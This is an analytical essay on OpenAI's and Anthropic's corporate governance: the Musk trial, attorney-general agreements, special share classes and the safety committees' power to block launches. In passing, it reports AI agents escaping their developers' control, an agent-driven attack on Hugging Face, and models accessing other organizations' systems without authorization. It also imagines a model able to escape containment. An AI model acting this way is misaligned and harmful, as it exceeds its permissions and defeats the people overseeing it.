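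Bonta's decision relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He and Jennings had access to confidential information and could consult professional advisers, so they may have had good grounds for accepting it. Not For Private Gain said outsiders could not assess the exchange without knowing the terms of the caps and the warrant.

### Musk v. OpenAI

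Musk pursued a separate challenge in federal court in Oakland. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that this money created a charitable trust, which legally requires the recipient to use a gift for an agreed charitable purpose. He needed a claim based on his own rights because California had refused to let him sue in the state's name.

Musk accused Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of breaching that trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping Brockman and Altman.

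Musk sought remedies that went far beyond what the attorneys general had obtained. He asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also wanted Altman off the board.

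The October 2025 agreements did not end Musk's suit. Another of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right that the California memorandum could not settle Musk's claims, since it expressly left other litigation unaffected. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to decide the claims without a trial, Law360 reported.

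Musk and OpenAI both tried to involve the attorneys general in their dispute. Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both offices to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The outcome of the three-week trial depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit, and Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was years too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. In May 2025, however, OpenAI's lawyers were still describing the for-profit arm as capped.

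On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have disregarded it, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies. Musk's damages expert had just begun to explain how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

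The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported, and made no finding on whether Altman or Brockman had wronged the charity. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Savitt is partly right, because the jury had to decide whose timeline to believe and rejected Musk's.

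Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court does not appear to have ruled. He will probably struggle to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Even if he wins, he may only get another trial.

### What no court has decided

The verdict did not resolve whether Musk's donations created an enforceable trust or whether OpenAI's leaders breached one. No court has decided whether the nonprofit received fair value in 2019 or 2025.

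The attorneys general's own powers remain just as uncertain. A judge might have ruled that OpenAI's directors could give up control of the business if they honestly believed a rich, independent charity would do more for humanity, or might have ruled that no price could justify it. OpenAI settled before a court decided the question, so the attorney general in the next such case can cite the settlement as an example but not as precedent.

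Frazier sees the episode as a flaw in the system, arguing that two state officials with limited resources and possibly conflicting views should not determine the structure of a company that might build AGI. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for frontier developers. He wrote in May 2025, before the two offices had shown that they could hire experts, cooperate for a year and negotiate detailed terms, so his worry about their capacity now looks somewhat overstated. His objection that so much depended on two particular state offices is harder to answer.

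The attorneys general had this power because OpenAI began as a charity. Meta, Anthropic and xAI did not, so no attorney general can accuse their directors of diverting assets that belong to humanity. California can still sue any of them for breaking ordinary laws, as it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but it cannot use charity law to demand a say in how they arrange their boards or divide their shares.

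Attorneys general are unlikely to gain the same power over many new companies. OpenAI's founders chose a charity because they expected donations to fund it, but people founding AI companies today know that frontier AI costs far too much for that. They can form a public benefit corporation (PBC) and claim much the same mission without giving an attorney general any supervisory role. Investors who watched OpenAI negotiate for a year over its structure will probably insist on a PBC.

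## How OpenAI's charter gives its nonprofit control

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, yet it chooses all of the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. The main weakness of this arrangement is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people who hold these powers would have to use them against a company they also run.

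Four documents set out the terms, and they bind different people:

- The PBC's charter, filed in Delaware, binds the company and its directors. It creates the Foundation's special shares and the rule on safety decisions.
- California's memorandum of understanding is a signed agreement between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Foundation. The PBC is not a party to it.
- Delaware's Statement of No Objection lists the conditions on which Attorney General Kathy Jennings let the restructuring go ahead. They largely match California's.
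- A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the Foundation's safety committee its right of approval. OpenAI has not published it.

A promise has more legal force in the corporate charter, or certificate of incorporation, than in the other documents. Both states required the PBC to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of the company's principles. It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

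### Class N stock

The Foundation's common stock, a stake of roughly 26 percent that has since been diluted, entitles it to part of the company's value, but its control comes from a separate class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N shares are unrelated and carry no vote.) According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections, so it can fill every board seat.

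The Foundation can also remove any director. Stockholders with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove directors too, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

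The shareholdings support Fried and Reiter. If every share outside the Foundation carries one vote, Microsoft could at first have blocked any removal alone, because it held more than a third of those shares. Dilution appears to have since taken Microsoft below a third, but removing a director without its help would still require about 95 percent of the shares held by the other investors and employees.

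Under the memorandum, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change the mission in its charter
- agree to a sale of the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder
- amend its corporate governance guidelines.

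These are all powers to refuse. The Foundation can't use them to make the PBC hire more safety researchers or build a different product.

None of these rights depends on how much common stock the Foundation owns. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn investors that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. It would then lose nothing when the share price fell, which investors may well dislike.

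The public might be better off if the Foundation sold its shares and its warrant, because it could then judge a launch without worrying about its own wealth. In September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so if delaying a launch cut the share price by 10 percent, it would lose about $20 billion that it could have given away. The warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, gives it another reason to prefer a fast launch.

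Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up control by relinquishing the Class N stock. The board must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. But he has no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

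### Safety decisions without profit

OpenAI's charter says that on "safety and security issues", directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". For these decisions, the rule replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the interests of stockholders, affected people and the public benefit. The charter also says that directors who comply have met their fiduciary duties and face no liability for doing so.

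In the earlier example, OpenAI's directors would not be allowed to consider the $2 billion cost of a year's delay, whereas an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that cost and release the model anyway.

Directors could still use the mission to justify decisions made for profit. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the charter mentions safe development only in a later sentence about what the company "may" support. A director could vote for a risky launch on the grounds that people need the model's benefits, or argue that OpenAI must earn enough to stay at the frontier, where it can influence how AGI turns out. Because both arguments appeal to the mission, a court would find it hard to tell when they were a cover for profit.

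It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers, because the charter doesn't define safety and security issues. The memorandum says only that they include everything the Foundation's safety committee does in that role. Fried and Reiter expect the category to be broad, because many AI projects are likely to raise some safety question. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

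### Can Delaware law support the clause?

The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate code, which puts a company under the direction of its board unless the code or the charter provides otherwise. That exception helps OpenAI because the clause is in the charter. Laster's opinion in the Meta case also helps, because he wrote that a charter can restrict directors' powers and would seem able to specify whose interests they serve.

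Section 365(a) poses a harder problem because it requires a PBC's board to balance all three interests and makes no exception for safety. A charter can't override a mandatory rule in the statute. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated this objection, because the clause refers to having "considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. On this theory, the balancing has already happened, and the mission takes priority on every question about safety.

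A court would probably accept that theory from directors who followed the clause. The safe harbor in Section 365(b) would easily cover an informed, disinterested decision to put humanity first on a safety question.

The theory would be harder to uphold if someone sued directors for breaking the clause, because they could reply that the statute required them to consider stockholders, whatever the charter said. No court appears to have ruled on that defense, so the clause is more useful for protecting cautious directors than for holding reckless ones liable.

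### The Safety and Security Committee

The clause relies on directors to check their own reasoning. The Safety and Security Committee is a further safeguard. Because it is a committee of the Foundation, its members owe their duties to the mission and need not consider stockholders when doing its work.

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in "model development and deployment", which covers testing as well as launches. It has the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

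The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board. He can attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. The memorandum doesn't stop the committee's other members from being PBC directors.

If the Foundation and the PBC disagree about what staff or technology the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC must provide it free of charge. The PBC therefore can't withhold these resources from the committee unless the Foundation's directors allow it.

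The committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC. Both are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far those powers reach. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. California must receive a copy of the contract.

The approval right is in a contract, so Section 141(a)'s exception for charters doesn't cover it. In 2024 the Court of Chancery cast serious doubt on contracts that let a stockholder veto a board's decisions, and the legislature responded by authorizing them. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its contract probably falls within the new rule.

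### The committee blocks a launch

Imagine that the committee refuses to approve a new model because tests suggest it could escape containment, but the PBC's board thinks the evidence is weak and wants to launch on Monday.

The committee's decision should prevail. The board can't overrule it by showing that the model passed OpenAI's tests. The memorandum lists halting a release among the committee's powers, so the board also can't easily claim that a launch has nothing to do with safety. The board may argue to the committee that delay would hurt humanity, but not that it would hurt investors.

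If the board launches anyway, several parties could try to stop it:

| Who could act | Against whom | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | The PBC, for breach of contract, or its directors, by removing them | Removal needs no court; the contract's choice of court is unpublished | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board |
| Delaware's attorney general | The Foundation's directors, for failing to protect the mission | Delaware Court of Chancery | Courts usually defer to directors' honest judgments |
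| California's attorney general | The Foundation, under the memorandum or charity law | San Francisco Superior Court | The PBC is not a party to the memorandum |
| The PBC's stockholders | The PBC's directors, for violating the charter | Probably the Delaware Court of Chancery | Most stockholders would expect to gain from the launch |

Members of the public who feared the model could not enforce any of these documents.

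The Foundation could act fastest, but if a simple majority decides, six of its 11 directors must agree. Suppose the PBC's nine directors split five to four in favor of launching and vote the same way at the Foundation. The four dissenters and the two directors who serve only the Foundation would together have six votes, enough to remove the five who favored launching. If the PBC's board instead split seven to two, those seven would also be a majority at the Foundation, which would support the launch.

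Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards are legally expected to reconsider their decisions when they change roles, because as Foundation directors they owe no duty to investors. They must attend annual training on this. But a director who has judged a model safe in one role is unlikely to find it dangerous in the other.

A Foundation majority that favored the launch could probably also replace committee members other than the chair, or narrow the committee's authority after giving Bonta advance notice.

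At that point only the attorneys general would be likely to sue. They might learn of the dispute too late, because the 21-day notice rule doesn't apply to launches. The PBC's executives have to be available to California quarterly, and more often as needed, but the state might not know it needed a meeting. A judge would hesitate to decide whether an AI model is dangerous, but could decide fairly easily whether the company had launched it without the committee's approval. California would probably ask for an order requiring the Foundation to use its powers over the PBC.

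### The first year

The committee has used its authority. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but it is not publicly known when the delays happened, how long they lasted or why they were needed, so they may have been short and inexpensive.

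Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on June 27, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It isn't known whether anyone told the committee, and an approval right is of little use if the decision never reaches it. The charter's ban on considering profit binds the board, but this decision seems to have been made well below that level.

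The committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the Foundation is supposed to check the PBC.

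Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: those on the safety-only rule, resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the PBC's directors. The PBC's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

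One of the commitments was that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. In July OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone.

Christiano's expertise makes the appointment more than a technicality. However, *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The report card appears to be by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups to which Bracy and Aguilar belong. It also objects to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares.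 The memorandum requires OpenAI to have robust conflict of interest policies, but OpenAI has not published the details.

An initial public offering (IPO) would put more pressure on the structure. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for one in June but had not decided on a date. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion.

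Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights don't depend on who owns the common stock. The Foundation would also have to approve most new kinds of stock that vote on directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the IPO. The contract deserves more attention because two boards with nearly the same members could amend it, and California need only receive a copy promptly.

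In May a member of EyesOnOpenAI, quoted by the Economic Security Project, urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before an IPO. Bonta can't cancel it alone, because termination requires both parties' written consent. But his promise not to object was conditional, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had withheld something important.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. Disputes under the memorandum also go to that court.

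But the suit does not appear to rely on the memorandum. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and its introduction mentions neither the memorandum nor charity law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the same two grounds. Bonta could conceivably still bring in charity law, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base claims on violations of other laws.

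California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. A spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

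Bonta could bring the same claims against a developer that had never been a charity. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The 42 attorneys general who began investigating OpenAI in June don't need charity law either. Stan reports that New York subpoenaed information on matters such as advertising, user data and the treatment of minors.

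The memorandum still has value, even though a breach would be hard to prove. It mostly guarantees a structure, and California would struggle to show that the structure was missing, because the committee exists and has used its powers. To prove that directors broke the safety-only rule, Bonta would need evidence of what they considered, and he alleges that OpenAI has stonewalled his subpoenas. Claims about misleading statements and a public danger don't require proof of the directors' reasons. Bonta also reserved all his rights in the memorandum, so a charity claim could follow if the lawsuit uncovers board records.

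California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every misleading statement or every person misled, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models. An order on testing could constrain OpenAI's daily work much more precisely than the memorandum does.

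Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

### Does the PBC form misfire?

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI uses the public benefit corporation form backwards. Delaware designed the form for businesses that want to add a public purpose, while OpenAI was a charity that wanted to make profit legitimate. Goldblatt identifies three resulting problems.

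First, the law now protects the wrong choices, because the balancing duty lets OpenAI's directors give up some of the mission for profit. They previously had to put the mission first. At an ordinary company, the same duty lets directors give up some profit for the public. Second, the charter excuses directors from damages for many of the decisions that a mission-driven company most needs to police. Third, nobody can measure whether directors have balanced correctly when the mission is as broad as benefiting humanity.

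The best reply to Goldblatt is that OpenAI's charter removes the balancing duty where the danger is greatest. Fried and Reiter, who were not responding to Goldblatt, argue that directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit because so many AI projects involve safety. The Foundation's directors are also bound by the mission when they use their vetoes, and Fried and Reiter worry that these directors have too much power over investors.

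The charter also weakens Goldblatt's point about damages. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance isn't disloyalty, but a director who knowingly considered profit in a safety decision would have broken a different rule. A court could treat that as bad faith, which no charter can excuse. Directors who were only careless about a danger would still pay no damages.

Goldblatt's argument is stronger on matters other than safety. When OpenAI decides how to lobby, price its products or show advertising, its directors can trade off the mission against profit in a way the old structure did not allow. The Foundation could replace those directors, but most of them also sit on its own board.

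Goldblatt also doubts that any structure could withstand sustained commercial pressure or a determined government. When the Department of Defense made demands of AI companies in February 2026, Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has more elaborate safeguards, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. That is plausible, but two companies' responses to one dispute are weak evidence about corporate form. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards applied, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

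## How Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders had to build a check on the company from corporate and trust law alone, because it was never a charity. Two shares now carry most of the power over the company, and neither entitles its owner to any money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

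The trust's directors can block a release that the founders want, as long as the trust keeps its board seats filled. The founders can't outvote those directors, but they can reportedly overrule the trust itself if employees join them.

### A stockholder with no interest in profit

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it reasoned that a PBC's directors may weigh the public's interests but answer only to stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a trust with its own class of shares (Class T) and a say in who sits on the board.

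Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can pursue an aim without having beneficiaries, whereas an ordinary trust manages property for particular people. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' returns, its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors already have a statutory duty to strike this balance, so the trustees have no separate instruction to put safety first.

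A Delaware trust company serves as an extra, administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. All three advised Anthropic on the trust's design.

The other five trustees hold no stock in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Fried and Reiter would call them mission guardians, meaning self-appointed people with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' returns. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original group, which also included Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

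The trust at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic's charter scheduled the third seat for May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Anthropic raised the money long before May 2027. By October 2026 the trust controlled four of the board's seven seats.

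Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions. Under the 2024 charter, for example, the trust got five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the company had to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Notice alone doesn't give it that power, so it would have to block them through its directors.

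### The failsafe

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to end it if it went wrong. Morley and his coauthors describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could do the same, but only until the trust gained a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

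The last of these, the failsafe, protected investors against trustees who used their power badly. The required supermajority would rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

Anthropic didn't publish the size of the supermajority or the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company would lose little by publishing them, unless the details were weak. The charter, which he later obtained from the State of Delaware, required 75 percent of the board to approve any amendment that changed the trust's powers. On a board of five, that meant four votes, including at least two from the trust's three directors.

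Such an amendment also needed a stockholder vote. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, from late 2025 the change could be approved either by holders of 85 percent of the voting power or by a vote that included 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. The founders therefore already had a special role in the failsafe before the listing.

These protections were strong but covered only the charter. If the trust agreement contained an easier way to dissolve the trust, stockholders could use that instead. By October 2026, loops could find no provision in the charter for overriding the trust, and inferred that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

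Anthropic was still keeping the trust's terms private on October 22, when Bilanz published its article. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Investors no longer have to infer the terms from the charter.

### Five classes of stock

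Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, calls the company's structure "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, only one of which is on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
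| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes, including the election of the remaining directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

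Classes T and F control different votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they shouldn't be added together as percentages of the same total. Between them, the trust and Founder LLC can choose the whole board.

New stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1 percent of the general votes. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together they own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, but they would keep that majority even if they gave away 98 percent.

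The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If a majority of them can't agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes, so the other stockholders would decide. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two people could direct a majority of the general votes.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters, but they won't control the board, because the trust's share of board seats has no expiration date. The directors will also begin serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A hostile investor could then win only a few seats at each annual election, and never a majority while the trust kept its share.

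Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends up with someone who doesn't have to pursue the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is limited, because they would have wide discretion over how to balance the public benefit against profit, and the new holder would have chosen most of them.

The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

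The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission let the offering proceed on November 18. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold for about $93.5 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), written on the first day of trading, describes the same division of votes between the trust and the founders.

### Who can overrule the trust

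In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is probably the most important change since 2023, because it leaves the decision largely to people who work at Anthropic.

Employees would vote through Class E. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. It remains unconfirmed what majorities founders and employees would need and whether the old failsafe survives.

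Even if the failsafe survives, outside investors probably can't use it alone. Class A shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the general votes, so their holders can't reach even a majority without the founders. If the old 85 percent threshold applied to these votes, Founder LLC would hold 50.1 points and need another 34.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. A rule that protected investors against the trustees would then depend on the founders' consent. Investors could act alone only if the trust's documents counted their votes separately.

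Employees are a more plausible check on the founders. They know more than investors do about how Anthropic builds its models, and some may have joined because of its mission. But they work for the founders, and many own stock that would lose value if Anthropic delayed a model. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a rival lose their Class E stock, so someone who quits over safety and joins a competitor loses any vote on whether the trust keeps its powers.

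### The trust's directors block a release

Suppose tests suggest a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The founders think the safeguards are good enough, but the trust's directors want six more months of work. The trust elected four of the board's seven members, and each member votes with the group that elected them.

The trust's directors win by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't change the result, because stockholders don't vote on product releases. The founders also can't fire the four directors, because only the trust can remove them without cause, and a disagreement about a model would not count as cause.

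The result depends on whether the trust has filled its seats. In October 2026 it had directors in only three of its four seats: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

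With one seat empty, the vote would be three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have approved the release. If the seat is still empty and the new charter keeps that rule, the founders would win. The trust's record on vacancies is therefore worrying. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that the trust hadn't replaced two departed trustees or filled a board seat, and in October 2026 it was also one trustee short.

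The directors would also have to hear about the danger before the launch. Anthropic tells investors that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and staff will usually decide when a model is ready. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee, so they should be well placed to see the test results. OpenAI's safety committee has a contractual right to approve releases. Unless Anthropic's committee has a similar right, someone would have to bring the dispute to the full board.

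The safe harbor for public benefit corporations would protect informed, disinterested directors whichever way they voted. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's are allowed to weigh six months of lost revenue against the danger.

The founders could still respond by asking the trustees to choose different directors, or by asking employees to help them overrule the trust. They could also warn the board about the financial risk of a long delay. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a long delay might cost Anthropic far more than the model's own sales. This gives Google some influence even though its Class N shares don't vote.

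If the trust's directors favored the launch and the trustees didn't, the trustees could replace those directors but could not order Anthropic to wait.

### The founders want a different charter

Suppose the founders want to weaken Anthropic's stated public benefit, which commits the company to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's sake. They propose removing the word "responsible", and the trust objects.

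The founders can win an ordinary stockholder vote by themselves, but the board has to propose the amendment first, and the trust can block it through its directors, who hold four of the seven seats. The trust could stop the founders from moving Anthropic out of Delaware in the same way, since a conversion also needs the board's approval.

The founders can also limit what the trust does. The trust's directors could propose a stricter safety clause like OpenAI's, but the founders could vote it down. The founders could also keep electing Dario Amodei to the board even if the trust's directors dismissed him as chief executive.

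The founders would find it harder to take away the trust's share or its power to elect directors. The trust owns all of Class T, and Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would adversely alter its powers. Before the listing, the charter also required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock.

If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees could together strip the trust of its powers, then elect a new board majority, and then amend the public benefit. The trust can therefore reliably prevail in a dispute with the founders only while enough employees support it, or at least don't care enough to vote against it.

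### No attorney general behind the trust

Neither charity law nor an agreement with an attorney general backs Anthropic's trust, so enforcement depends on the trustees, the company and its stockholders.

If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trust could sue in Delaware as a stockholder. That should be a fairly easy case, because a judge would only have to decide who won an election. Trustees who neglect their job are much harder to deal with. According to Morley and his coauthors, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Both could lose profits if the trustees did their job, so they have little reason to complain about trustees who are too lenient.

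Stein-Perlman worried that stockholders could use this right to control the trust. Someone he consulted told him it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. That seems right, but it means the public can't sue trustees for doing too little, even though stockholders can sue them for going too far. A stockholder who brings a balancing suit would sue Anthropic's directors, not the trustees.

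Anthropic's structure avoids two of OpenAI's problems. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company they are supposed to check, whereas none of Anthropic's four trustees in October was a director. The Foundation also loses money when a delay lowers the share price. The trust's share pays nothing, and Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity.

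However, the trust has a weaker claim on the company's help than OpenAI's Foundation does. The trust can ask for any information or resources it reasonably needs, but Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board settles disagreements over what staff and technology the Foundation needs.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

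Anthropic warns on the cover of its prospectus that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. It also tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Investors who bought after reading this will find it hard to argue that Anthropic misled them about who was in charge, or that its directors had promised to maximize profit.

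Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is a gift of 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. But a company can give away stock without delaying any of its models, so the gift is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors would do about a dangerous model.

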